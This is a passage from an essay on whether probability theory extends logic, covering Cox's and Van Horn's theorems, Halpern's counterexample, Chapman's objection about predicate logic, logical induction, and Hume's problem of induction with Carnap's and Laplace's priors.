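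Van Horn replies by restricting the theory to definite propositions, as Jaynes did. "Jim is over six feet" is true or false even if we have only seen him sitting down, and plausibility measures our uncertainty about it. "Jim is tall" can be partly true even when we know Jim's height exactly, so a measure of uncertainty does not measure how true it is. We can still reason about the definite proposition that Mary said Jim was tall. This restriction is sensible, but it concedes the objection. Cox's theorem extends classical logic, and only the part that deals with "and", "or" and "not", without "all" and "some". It gives no reason to use probability where classical logic itself is in doubt.

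### Halpern's twelve outcomes

Neither Cox nor Jaynes listed the fifth assumption, that plausibilities leave no gaps, but the theorem fails without it. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2011) shows this by constructing a system of beliefs about twelve possible outcomes that meets the other conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

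Halpern puts the outcomes in four groups of three and gives each outcome a weight. Within a group, beliefs are ratios of weights, as in ordinary probability, with one exception. When all three outcomes of the last group are still possible, the belief in outcome 10 is slightly too low, because Halpern has moved a small weight δ from outcome 10 to outcome 11. The table leaves out a large factor by which he multiplies all the weights in each later group.

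| Outcomes | Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two, given all three | First outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row *F* has to turn the first two fractions into the third. We can use *F* to combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. If we start with 5/11 and 11/19, the second row gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 by the fourth row. If we start with 3/5 and 5/11, the first row gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 by the third row. The results differ, so *F* is not associative.

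The first step of Cox's proof does not rule this out, because it establishes associativity only for three numbers that occur together as the plausibilities of C, of B given C, and of A given both B and C. Halpern's example has only twelve outcomes, so most combinations of three numbers, including 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, never occur together in this way. If plausibilities leave no gaps, the combinations that do occur come as close as we like to any three numbers, and continuity then extends associativity to all combinations.

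This matters little in practice. Halpern's reasoner obeys the sum rule exactly and breaks the product rule in only one place, by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small. Halpern suspects that all such systems are close to probability in some sense, and he does not recommend abandoning probability. But the missing assumption excludes every problem with a fixed, finite set of plausibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, note that most correct versions of the theorem do not cover the roll of two fair dice. This is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets of propositions.

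The theorem can be repaired in several ways. Van Horn argues that a logic should be universal, so that the same *F* and *S* apply to every subject and every state of information about it. Even a single question can then have a continuous range of plausibilities. Suppose all we know about a point is that it lies on the outline of a right-angled triangle. The plausibility that it is on the vertical side should grow smoothly as we imagine taller triangles. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, agrees that the theorem holds if the same functions apply across a rich enough family of finite problems, and he thinks Cox and Jaynes had something like this in mind. He also corrects his earlier paper, because Cox had realised that *F* must be associative for all numbers and had simply assumed it. Halpern thinks this makes matters worse, since associativity and smoothness together already give multiplication.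 He still objects that every version he knows of rules out beliefs that come in a limited number of grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". People seem to manage with such beliefs most of the time, but Van Horn questions why anyone would want them.

Terenin and Draper replace the fifth assumption with one about repetition. If the rules hold for one roll of a die, they must also hold for two separate rolls considered together. We can then take a proposition with plausibility 3/5 from one repetition, one with 5/11 from the next and one with 11/19 from a third. The three numbers now occur together, so associativity has to hold for them. This version covers the dice, and it seems the most natural of the repairs. Terenin and Draper remark on the irony that the argument relies on repeated events, the core of the frequentist view.

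Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, replace continuity with the assumption that plausibility should not depend on the choice of units. In their proof, this means that multiplying the first input of *F* by a constant multiplies the output by the same constant. Then *F*(*x*, *y*) = *x* × *F*(1, *y*), and since *F*(1, *y*) = *y*, *F* is multiplication. Halpern's example violates the scaling condition. But the product rule follows so quickly from this condition that the proof is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted the rule.

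### Does ignorance have a probability?

Norton's main objection concerns additivity. In an example he takes from Keynes, we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no reason to favour any of the three, we might give France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, and with no reason to favour France or the British Isles, we might give France 1/2. Most writers blame this conflict on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities alike if we have no grounds for distinguishing them. Norton considers that rule a truism and blames the assumption that support must be a probability.

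Norton proposes that in complete ignorance every proposition that could be either true or false has the same support, which he calls *I*. France has support *I*, and so do Ireland, Great Britain and the British Isles. Additivity fails, since the support for the British Isles is no greater than the support for either of its parts. Norton argues that this describes more than a confused mind, because some indeterministic physical systems allow several outcomes, none of which has a probability, and reasoning about those systems should follow the same pattern.

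His harder case is a glass of wine mixed with water, in which the ratio of wine to water is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over that ratio, the probability of less wine than water is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, which lies in the same range, the probability is 2/3. Jaynes looked for changes in the description of a problem that leave our information the same, and required the probabilities to stay the same as well. Van Horn concedes that this does not always work, because there may be too few such changes to single out one answer, or so many that no answer satisfies them all.

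Norton's alternative also has a drawback. On his account, we have no more reason to expect a ratio below 1.9 than a ratio below 1, even though the ratio is below 1.9 whenever it is below 1, and in other cases too. Anyone offered the same prize for betting correctly on either would choose 1.9. Although probability theory gives too many answers about the wine, Norton's logic rules out a comparison that seems obvious even to someone who knows nothing else about the glass.

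Norton also objects to every proof of this kind. He argues that the premises of a deductive argument must together be at least as strong as its conclusion, so a proof that beliefs should be probabilities must already assume this in its premises. That is true of all proofs, and people still learn from them. Someone who has never thought about the product rule may be quite sure that the order in which we join propositions should not matter. The theorem shows such a person what else they are committed to. It cannot persuade someone like Norton, who rejects the premises after seeing what they imply. He accepts probability where background facts justify using it, as when physics supplies the chances.

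### Van Horn's theorem

Van Horn's later paper, *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), presents a theorem designed to leave less room for these disputes. It has four requirements, each modelled on a property of classical logic. It does not use the functions *F* and *S*, and it does not assume that plausibilities are numbers or even that we can always compare them.

1. Replacing a proposition or the premise with a logically equivalent one does not change a plausibility.
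2. Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of anything that does not mention it.
3. Adding irrelevant information, which shares no symbols with the question or the premise, does not change a plausibility.
4. If, given the premise, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

The result concerns truth assignments. A truth assignment is a way of marking each basic proposition true or false, and it satisfies a statement if the statement comes out true. Van Horn proves that, up to a change of scale, plausibility must be a share of truth assignments:

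$$P(A \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of truth assignments satisfying both A and X}}{\text{number of truth assignments satisfying X}}$$

For example, if X is "A or B", three assignments satisfy it: both true, only A true, and only B true. A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

In outline, the proof starts by giving each assignment that satisfies X a new name. The first two requirements then let us restate any question in the form "exactly one of these *n* possibilities is true; is it one of the first *m*?" The plausibility can therefore depend only on *m* and *n*. Adding an irrelevant choice among *k* alternatives multiplies both numbers by *k* but, by the third requirement, leaves the plausibility unchanged, so only the ratio *m*/*n* matters. The fourth requirement makes the plausibility strictly increase with this ratio. The sum and product rules then follow from counting.

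Van Horn applies the formula to a puzzle by the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes each have two drawers, with a coin in each drawer. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds one of each. We open the first drawer of the second box and find gold, and we want the probability that its other drawer also holds gold. We have to count the possible contents of all three boxes, because considering only the second box, which must be either the gold one or the mixed one, would wrongly suggest 1/2. If we list the coins in the first and second drawer of every box, with G for gold and S for silver, six cases fit what we found.

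| Case | First box | Second box | Third box | Is the other coin gold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, G | G, S | S, S | No |
| 2 | S, S | G, S | G, G | No |
| 3 | G, S | G, G | S, S | Yes |
| 4 | S, G | G, G | S, S | Yes |
| 5 | S, S | G, G | G, S | Yes |
| 6 | S, S | G, G | S, G | Yes |

The other coin is gold in four of the six cases, so the answer is 2/3. If the second box is the mixed one, its coins can be only one way round, because we found gold in its first drawer. If the second box is the gold one, the mixed box is elsewhere and its coins could be either way round, so there are twice as many cases. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer, because the gold box was certain to have gold in its first drawer and the mixed box had only an even chance.

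Shafer's objections about real numbers and functions no longer apply directly to the theorem. Halpern's objection is much weaker, although Van Horn gets his unbroken range of plausibilities by assuming an endless supply of symbols and one plausibility function for all subjects. The theorem also gives a clear answer to Keynes's puzzle. If the premise lists three countries, France has probability 1/3, and introducing the name "British Isles" for two of them does not change that probability.

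Other difficulties remain. Van Horn deliberately keeps the law of excluded middle. Norton would reject the fourth requirement, since on his view Ireland and the British Isles have equal support. The wine and water problem is still unsolved, because the probability is 1/3 if the premise lists many equal steps in one ratio and 2/3 if it lists equal steps in the other. The formula also counts all truth assignments equally, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected because it seemed to make learning from experience impossible. Van Horn gets unequal probabilities by putting hidden details into the premise. To give rain a probability of 0.3, for example, the premise could describe ten hidden states of the weather, with rain in three of them. He leaves open whether everything we know can take this form, and it is unclear where the ten states would come from.

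### Bets, accuracy and premise 2

Other arguments lead to the same rules from different assumptions. In the statistician Bruno de Finetti's betting argument, you name a price for a promise to pay 1 if A is true, and an opponent decides whether to buy the promise from you or sell it to you. If you price both rain and no rain at 0.4, the opponent buys both promises for 0.8 and collects 1 whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the rules of probability protect you from a guaranteed loss. Norton answers that a sensible person could refuse to bet, or could name a lower price for buying than for selling. Accuracy arguments are based on closeness to the truth instead of money. If we score beliefs by their squared distance from 1 for what is true and 0 for what is false, believing both rain and no rain to degree 0.4 is worse than believing both to degree 0.5 whatever the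 weather, because the total error is 0.52 instead of 0.5. But if we use the plain distance instead of its square, both pairs score 1, so this argument depends on the choice of score. Each argument can persuade people who doubt the assumptions of the others, but the betting and accuracy arguments, like Cox's, begin by giving each proposition a single number, so Shafer's objection applies to all three.

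Premise 2 therefore has good support as a claim about how beliefs must fit together, for anyone who accepts the assumptions. A policeman who assigns probability 0.99 to the masked man being a burglar and 0.5 to his not being one has made a mistake, whatever he saw. But coherence requires much less than most people mean by correct reasoning. The policeman who started from odds of guilt of 1 to 1,000 ended at 100 to 1 for guilt. A colleague who sees the same scene and uses the same likelihood ratio, but starts from 1 to a billion, ends at 10,000 to 1 for innocence. Both have followed the rules, and Cox's theorem gives no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other.

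## How much of logic probability theory covers

"Burglar" and "not a burglar" obviously exclude each other, but other logical relations are harder to see. Some depend on the content of propositions about particular objects, and some take a long proof to establish. Coherent beliefs must be consistent with all of these relations, so premise 2 depends on how much of logic the rules of probability include and how much a reasoner has to supply.

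### Propositional and predicate logic

Propositional logic deals with whole sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not". The argument "If it rains, it is cloudy; it is raining; therefore it is cloudy" is valid in this logic, and stays valid if we replace the sentences about rain and clouds with any others. The argument "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal" is not valid in propositional logic, because we can only label its three sentences *a*, *b* and *c*, and *a* and *b* can then be true while *c* is false.

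Predicate logic, which Gottlob Frege developed in the late nineteenth century, also represents the parts of a sentence. It has names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "all" and "some". The first premise becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is human, then *x* is mortal". Putting Socrates in place of *x* gives "if Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal", and propositional logic can derive the conclusion from there. One quantifier can also stand inside another, and then their order matters. "For every vertebrate there is some animal that is its father" is roughly true, but "there is some animal that is the father of every vertebrate" is absurd.

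Cox's and Van Horn's theorems cover only propositional logic. If *a* and *b* are all we know about Socrates, two truth assignments are possible, one with *c* true and one with *c* false. Van Horn's formula then assigns a probability of 1/2 to Socrates being mortal.

### Chapman's objection

David Chapman, who used to work in artificial intelligence, argues in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay in his web book Meaningness, that probability theory extends only propositional logic, not any stronger logic. Both systems have rules that treat each proposition as an indivisible unit. Chapman adds that Jaynes was confused about this from the start. The "strong syllogism" that Jaynes traced to Aristotle is a rule of propositional logic, whereas the Socrates argument needs the quantifier "all".

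Scientists write general claims as probabilities, such as Chapman's example using two of Lewis Carroll's creatures, *p*(boojum | snark) = 0.4. The formula doesn't specify that both terms refer to the same creature, though a sensible reader assumes they do. Someone could therefore learn that Carlotta is a snark and conclude that Edward may be a boojum without contradicting the formula. To rule that out, we have to write "for every *x*, the probability that *x* is a boojum, given that *x* is a snark, is 0.4". Both the quantifier and the step from "every *x*" to Edward belong to predicate logic.

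Chapman's harder case goes from the particular to the general. Suppose we believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests on a vertebrate called Edward give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is his father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman says that these results should change our belief about vertebrates, but that how to change it is outside the scope of probability theory.

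That goes too far. If all three figures rest on the same evidence, the probability that Arthur is not the father, or Harold is not, or the two are the same animal, is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. So Edward has two fathers with a probability of at least 0.97. That would refute the generalisation, so the generalisation's probability is at most 0.03. The rules of probability give this answer only after we notice that a fact about Edward contradicts a claim about every vertebrate, and they do not help us notice it.

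### Three replies

*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a blog post replying to Chapman, treats the question about fathers as an ordinary choice between two models, one in which every vertebrate has one father and one in which every vertebrate has one or two. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of each model given the DNA. The post also points out that Jaynes conditions every probability on background information, which can specify what "snark" refers to. This is how a scientist would in fact proceed. But to apply Bayes's theorem, we need the likelihood of Edward's DNA under each model, and to find that we must first work out what a claim about every vertebrate implies for Edward.

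Van Horn replied to Chapman in 2017 in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, on the site Bayesium Analytics. He agrees that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, which he had thought too obvious to mention. He also agrees that Jaynes, who was not versed in mathematical logic, failed to say which logic he was extending. Van Horn still defends Jaynes's main claim, because his own theorem makes probability the only acceptable extension of propositional logic. In his view, predicate logic is for building the mathematical models to which we then apply probability.

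Other defenders of Jaynes deny that "all" poses any special difficulty, since it is only a long "and". If ten ravens and ten crows are each either black or white, there are 2²⁰ ways to colour them, about a million. Once each colouring has a probability, so does "all the ravens are black" or "some crow is white". Relations are no different in principle. The 20 birds form 400 ordered pairs, counting each bird paired with itself, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns of which bird has pecked which, a number with 121 digits.

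This reply is correct for a finite list of named objects, although nobody could store 2⁴⁰⁰ probabilities. It does not cover statements about "every number", because a finite "and" cannot include them all. The obvious remedy is to take a limit.

### Gaifman's condition

The logician Haim Gaifman did this in 1964. As Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, recounts, Gaifman and then Dana Scott and Peter Krauss worked out what consistency and consequence mean for probabilities on the sentences of predicate logic, by analogy with the deductive case. If *ψ*(*x*) says something about *x*, and the names 1, 2, 3 and so on cover all the objects, Gaifman's condition is

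$$p(\text{for all } x,\ \psi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} p(\psi(1) \text{ and } \psi(2) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } \psi(n))$$

The probability of a "some" sentence is in the same way the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer "or" sentences.

Suppose we give probability 1/2 to a law that makes every raven in an endless series black, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that a separate toss of a fair coin decides each raven's colour. The probability that the first *n* are black is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which falls towards 1/2 as *n* grows, so "all ravens are black" has probability 1/2. After we observe ten black ravens, that probability rises to 0.999. If we had instead given each raven an independent probability of 0.99 of being black, the first thousand would all be black with probability 0.00004, and the limit would be 0, so no number of black ravens could raise the probability that all are black.

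In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) extended this approach to higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions and can express most of mathematics. They proved that some assignments of probability satisfy Gaifman's condition, agree with deduction where probabilities are 0 or 1, and let evidence confirm universal hypotheses. They also wanted to avoid giving probability 0 to any sentence that could be true, but Gaifman's condition forces some such sentences to have probability 0. For example, if "Socrates" is the only name in the language, "Socrates is mortal but someone is not" is consistent but gets probability 0, because under the condition "someone" covers only named individuals.

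This work partly closes the gap that Chapman pointed out. Sentences with "all" and "some" can now have probabilities, and if the premises are certain, so is the conclusion that Socrates is mortal. To get this result, the work assumes predicate logic and requires each of its truths to have probability 1.

Chapman also worries about sentences that mix quantifiers and probabilities more freely, such as "the probability is 0.8 that, for every *x*, the probability that a snark *x* is a boojum is 0.4". Simple cases are familiar. The factory inspector could be 80 per cent sure that an engine has a fault rate of 0.04, where the fault rate is a frequency and the 80 per cent is a degree of belief. But general systems soon become unmanageable. Speranski (2025) studied a logic that can quantify over events and compare their probabilities. A program can decide which statements of the form "for all events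 there are events such that" hold, but no program can do the same for statements that begin "there are events such that for all events".

### The price in computability

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for empirical science. He also wanted its probabilities to be accessible, since he thought of such a logic as "a design for a 'learning machine'". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two aims conflict as soon as the language includes arithmetic.

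They start from a system that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which adds empirical vocabulary to arithmetic and gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. If some formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, it would also define arithmetical truth, because the true sentences of arithmetic are exactly those with probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so none can define the probabilities. Since arithmetic can define anything that a program can compute, no program can compute the probabilities either.

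Mercier and colleagues prove that, as long as Gaifman's condition stays, it does not help to weaken the requirement and demand probability 1 only for what the usual axioms of arithmetic prove. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why. We can settle each instance by calculation, so each has probability 0 or 1. If every instance is true, every finite "and" of instances has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the conjecture does too. If one is false, the conjecture has probability 0. The reasoner is therefore certain and correct about whether the conjecture is true, without a proof. The same argument, applied to sentences with more and more quantifiers, covers all of arithmetic.

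Dropping Gaifman's condition helps somewhat, because a program can then produce estimates that converge on the right probability. But its output never shows how close the latest estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. No program can do better. A program that could compute the probabilities could also go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation, whichever it found to have a positive probability together with everything accepted so far. The result would be a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can generate one.

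### Certainty about every theorem

Even where computation is possible in principle, coherence requires too much of it. A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what it is certain of, however long the proof. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic, a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms is also certain of the conjecture, whether or not anyone has found a proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka, although the statistician I. J. Good had noticed it in 1950.

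Pólya meant his patterns to apply to mathematical conjectures, which Jaynes should have found awkward. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms gives every provable conjecture probability 1, and every refutable one probability 0, before anyone checks its consequences.

The digit of π at position 10^1,000,000 is far beyond the reach of any computer. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, which is the only sensible answer. These probabilities look coherent because they add up to 1, but the rules of probability forbid them, since the definition of π already determines the digit. If it is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic just as "1 + 1 = 2" does, and must have probability 1. If it is not a 7, that statement must have probability 0.

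De Finetti's betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose someone charges 0.1 for a promise to pay 1 if the digit is a 7. If the buyer has already worked out that it is a 7, the seller is certain to lose money. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows one more fact can therefore exploit anyone who does not know all of logic.

We could relax the rules by requiring certainty only about theorems with short proofs, an approach that *Inductive Coherence* (2016) attributes to the researcher Abram Demski. This permits a probability of 1/10 for the digit, but it does not by itself explain why 1/10 is better than 9/10. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned *A* and that *A* implies *B* be certain of *B*. This rule is modest and attractive, but it does not explain why 1/10 is better either.

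### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that does favour 1/10. The paper weakens de Finetti's argument to one that protects a reasoner only from opponents with limited computing time.

A reasoner's probabilities for mathematical sentences can be modeled as share prices in a market, where a share is worth a dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists everything that follows from the axioms. By day *n*, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

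Each trader is a computer program that takes the prices so far each day and outputs what to buy and sell. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its holdings can lose only a limited amount of value but can gain an unlimited amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

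A permanent price of 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" would violate this criterion. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem appeared on the list, gain 50 cents with each purchase. Traders can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence and its negation both cost 40 cents, buying the pair brings in a dollar for 80 cents, as with de Finetti's promises about rain. This works even for sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market which paid only on proof would price provability instead of truth. Such a market might never pay on either share in the pair, so their prices would not have to add up to a dollar.

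For π, Garrabrant and colleagues use one statement a day. Each says that a certain digit is a 7, and the positions of the digits grow so fast that the theorem prover falls further behind each day. If the prices of these statements stayed at 5 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying a share, waiting until the theorem prover settled it, and then buying another. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so a hundred shares would cost $5 and bring in about $10. At 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling instead. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents. This assumes that no trader can find a pattern that predicts some of the sevens, an assumption that seems very likely to hold for π. When the theorem prover reaches a particular digit, the price of that statement moves to a dollar or to zero.

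Prices also become accurate before a proof is found when there is a pattern to find. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and the axioms do not prove that its output is always one of these. Running it on input *n* would prove that the output for that *n* is 0, 1 or 2. After enough of these statements have turned out true, the price of the *n*th is close to a dollar by day *n*, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run. The reasoner can therefore make Pólya's kind of inference.

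To build such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the possible traders, limit each one's budget, and combine them into one trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, whichever sentences are true. Such prices exist only because a trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. Otherwise the sentence "This sentence's price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since it would be worth buying at 49 cents and selling at 50.

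The price of each sentence settles in the long run, and the final prices obey the rules of probability but do not satisfy Gaifman's condition. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every universal statement as it checks all the instances. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable, for example, its final price would be below a dollar.

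Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm runs extremely slowly, and nobody can direct it to the question they care about. No program can calculate how long to wait for the price of a theorem to come near a dollar. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem, by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day when its price was too low for a theorem by that day, and no program can decide this for every sentence. The criterion also concerns only the long run. A market could have absurd prices for its first million days and still satisfy it, so no finite set of answers could show that a machine meets this standard.

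### What premise 2 takes for granted

The rules of probability describe how to spread belief over a set of possibilities and how to shift it when evidence arrives. They do this well in the factory inspector and policeman examples, where the possibilities are few and it is obvious which exclude which. But they presuppose the reasoning that sets up such a problem, such as applying a general claim to a particular case, following a chain of deductions to find what a hypothesis predicts, or discovering that two descriptions cannot both be true. Jaynes was right that deductive logic is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. However, the rules give no method for finding which propositions have those values, and finding them is most of the work in mathematics and much of it in science.

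Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that the rules of probability are all there is to reasoning well from evidence. It is still defensible if it means that they are the right standard for someone who already knows the relevant logic. No computer or person can meet that standard for all of arithmetic, so an incoherent belief about a distant digit of π is no evidence that a machine does not reason. Premise 3 then depends more on what "closely enough" means, because every real system will break the rules somewhere.

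## Inductive inference: why consistency alone does not teach us from experience

Two policemen who see the same scene and follow the same rules of probability can reach opposite conclusions if they start from different odds. With some starting odds, a reasoner can obey all of these rules, watch the sun rise every morning for a thousand years, and still think tomorrow's sunrise no more likely than heads on a fair coin. To learn from experience, a reasoner needs something besides consistency, and Hume argued that nobody can justify that further requirement.

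### Hume's argument

The argument about the bread has four premises.

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved ones resemble the observed ones.
2. We can support an assumption only by demonstration, meaning deduction from what we know without experience, or by experience.
3. Demonstration cannot support this assumption, because nature could change its course tomorrow without contradiction.
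4. Experience cannot support it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it.

If all four are true, we have no good reason to expect the next loaf to nourish us.

Everyone admits that induction sometimes fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that the third premise needs the stronger claim that we can suppose without contradiction that inductive inferences are *unlikely* to succeed. So weakening "the next loaf will nourish us" to "the next loaf will probably nourish us" doesn't help.

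The first premise is the easiest to attack. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused "every induction needs some assumption" with "there is some assumption that every induction needs". This is like inferring that one animal fathered every vertebrate because every vertebrate has a father. Someone buying bread relies on facts about wheat and bakers, while a physicist who tests one copper wire and concludes that all copper conducts relies on facts about metals. We can then support one assumption with others without arguing in a circle. But Sober conceded that those others need support too, so a regress replaces the circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than one enormous assumption that nobody could test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, and a sceptic can question the last assumption in the chain as easily as the first.

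Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts Hume's argument and draws from it the positive lesson that a sound inductive inference needs, besides its data, at least one assumption that gives more weight to some of the possibilities the data leave open than to others. Howson calls this a great logical discovery, and probability theory lets us state it exactly.

### A coherent reasoner who never learns

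The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began his work on inductive logic with complete descriptions of very small worlds, which he called state-descriptions. Suppose a world contains four ravens, each either black or not. A state-description specifies which ravens are black, so there are 16 possible state-descriptions. Giving each a probability of 1/16 seems impartial.

If the first three ravens turn out to be black, two descriptions remain, one with a black fourth raven and one without. They are equally probable, so the probability that the fourth raven is black is 1/2, just as it was before we saw any ravens. The size of the world makes no difference, because each further raven doubles the number of descriptions:

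$$p(\text{next is black} \mid \text{first } n \text{ are black}) = \frac{(1/2)^{n+1}}{(1/2)^n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

George Boole noticed this in 1854 for balls drawn from a bag. Carnap rejected the equal measure for this reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a passage in which he equated using the measure with a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

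Yet someone who uses the equal measure breaks no rule of probability and treats all the ravens alike, as Jaynes's desideratum of consistency requires of someone who knows nothing that distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a coherent reasoner who rules out no state-description in advance and treats all the members of an endless series alike. Seeing a black raven cannot make this reasoner less confident that the next one will be black, but it need not make them more confident. Nobody can derive from the rules of probability alone that past cases are evidence about future ones, which is Hume's third premise in mathematical form.

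Anyone who uses the equal measure holds very strong opinions, even though the measure looks like a way of expressing ignorance. Before looking at any of a thousand ravens, this person is 99.9 per cent sure that between 450 and 550 of them are black, because about half the ravens are black in the great majority of descriptions. Schurz (2019) explains in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that, for an endless series, the same person is certain that exactly half will be black in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence of colours. Someone who believed that would be right not to look for patterns.

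### Laplace's rule

In 1950 Carnap proposed instead that we be impartial about *how many* ravens are black. The number can be anything from zero to four, so each total gets probability 1/5, divided equally among the descriptions with that total.

| Black ravens | Descriptions | Probability of each if all descriptions are equal | Probability of each if all totals are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
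| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

After three black ravens, the same two descriptions remain, but this measure assigns them probabilities of 1/5 and 1/20. The fourth raven is therefore black with probability 4/5. The measure assigns higher probabilities to uniform worlds because fewer descriptions share their total.

Laplace had reached the same answer by another route. Let *θ* be the unknown proportion of successes in an endless series of trials, and let the prior spread probability evenly over all values of *θ* from 0 to 1. If we knew *θ*, the probability of *k* successes in a row would be *θ*ᵏ. Since we do not, we average over the prior:

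$$p(k \text{ successes in a row}) = \int_0^1 \theta^k \, d\theta = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The probability of another success after *k* in a row is the probability of *k* + 1 in a row divided by the probability of *k* in a row:

$$\frac{1/(k+2)}{1/(k+1)} = \frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run. It gives 1/2 before any trials, 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten. With the equal measure on descriptions, the answer after ten successes is still 1/2. Both calculations use the same evidence and the same rules of probability, and differ only in the prior.

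There are many other priors to choose from. In 1952 Carnap published a whole family of inductive methods with an adjustable number, λ, that determines how slowly a reasoner learns. If *k* of *n* ravens have been black, the probability that the next one is black is

$$\frac{k + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}$$

This treats the prior as if it were λ ravens already observed, half of them black. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. After ten black ravens, a λ of 20 gives 2/3 and a λ of 200 gives about 0.52. As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches 1/2, the same as for the reasoner who never learns. Setting λ to 0 gives certainty after a single black raven.

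Carnap suggested at the time that people could change their inductive method as they would change a saw or a car, when another seemed to serve them better. This is sensible, but choosing a method because it has worked well is itself an induction. Carnap later preferred to base the choice on theoretical principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The probability of a universal law

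Laplace's prior gives the law "every trial succeeds" a probability of 0, because the probability of *N* successes in a row is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches 0 as *N* grows. Evidence cannot raise the law's probability above 0. After *n* successes, the probability that the next *m* trials also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For someone who has seen ten black ravens, the probability of being black is about 0.52 for the next ten ravens together, 0.01 for the next thousand, and 0 for all the rest. This person is fairly confident that the next raven will be black, but also certain that some raven is not black.

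Carnap had the same problem and argued that we need only the probability of the next case. A physicist who thinks a law might be exactly true will want more than that. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys therefore changed the prior. He gave a probability of 1/2 to the single value *θ* = 1, where every trial succeeds, and spread the other 1/2 evenly as Laplace had done. If the law is true, *n* successes in a row have probability 1. If it is false, they have probability 1/(*n* + 1), as before. By Bayes's theorem,

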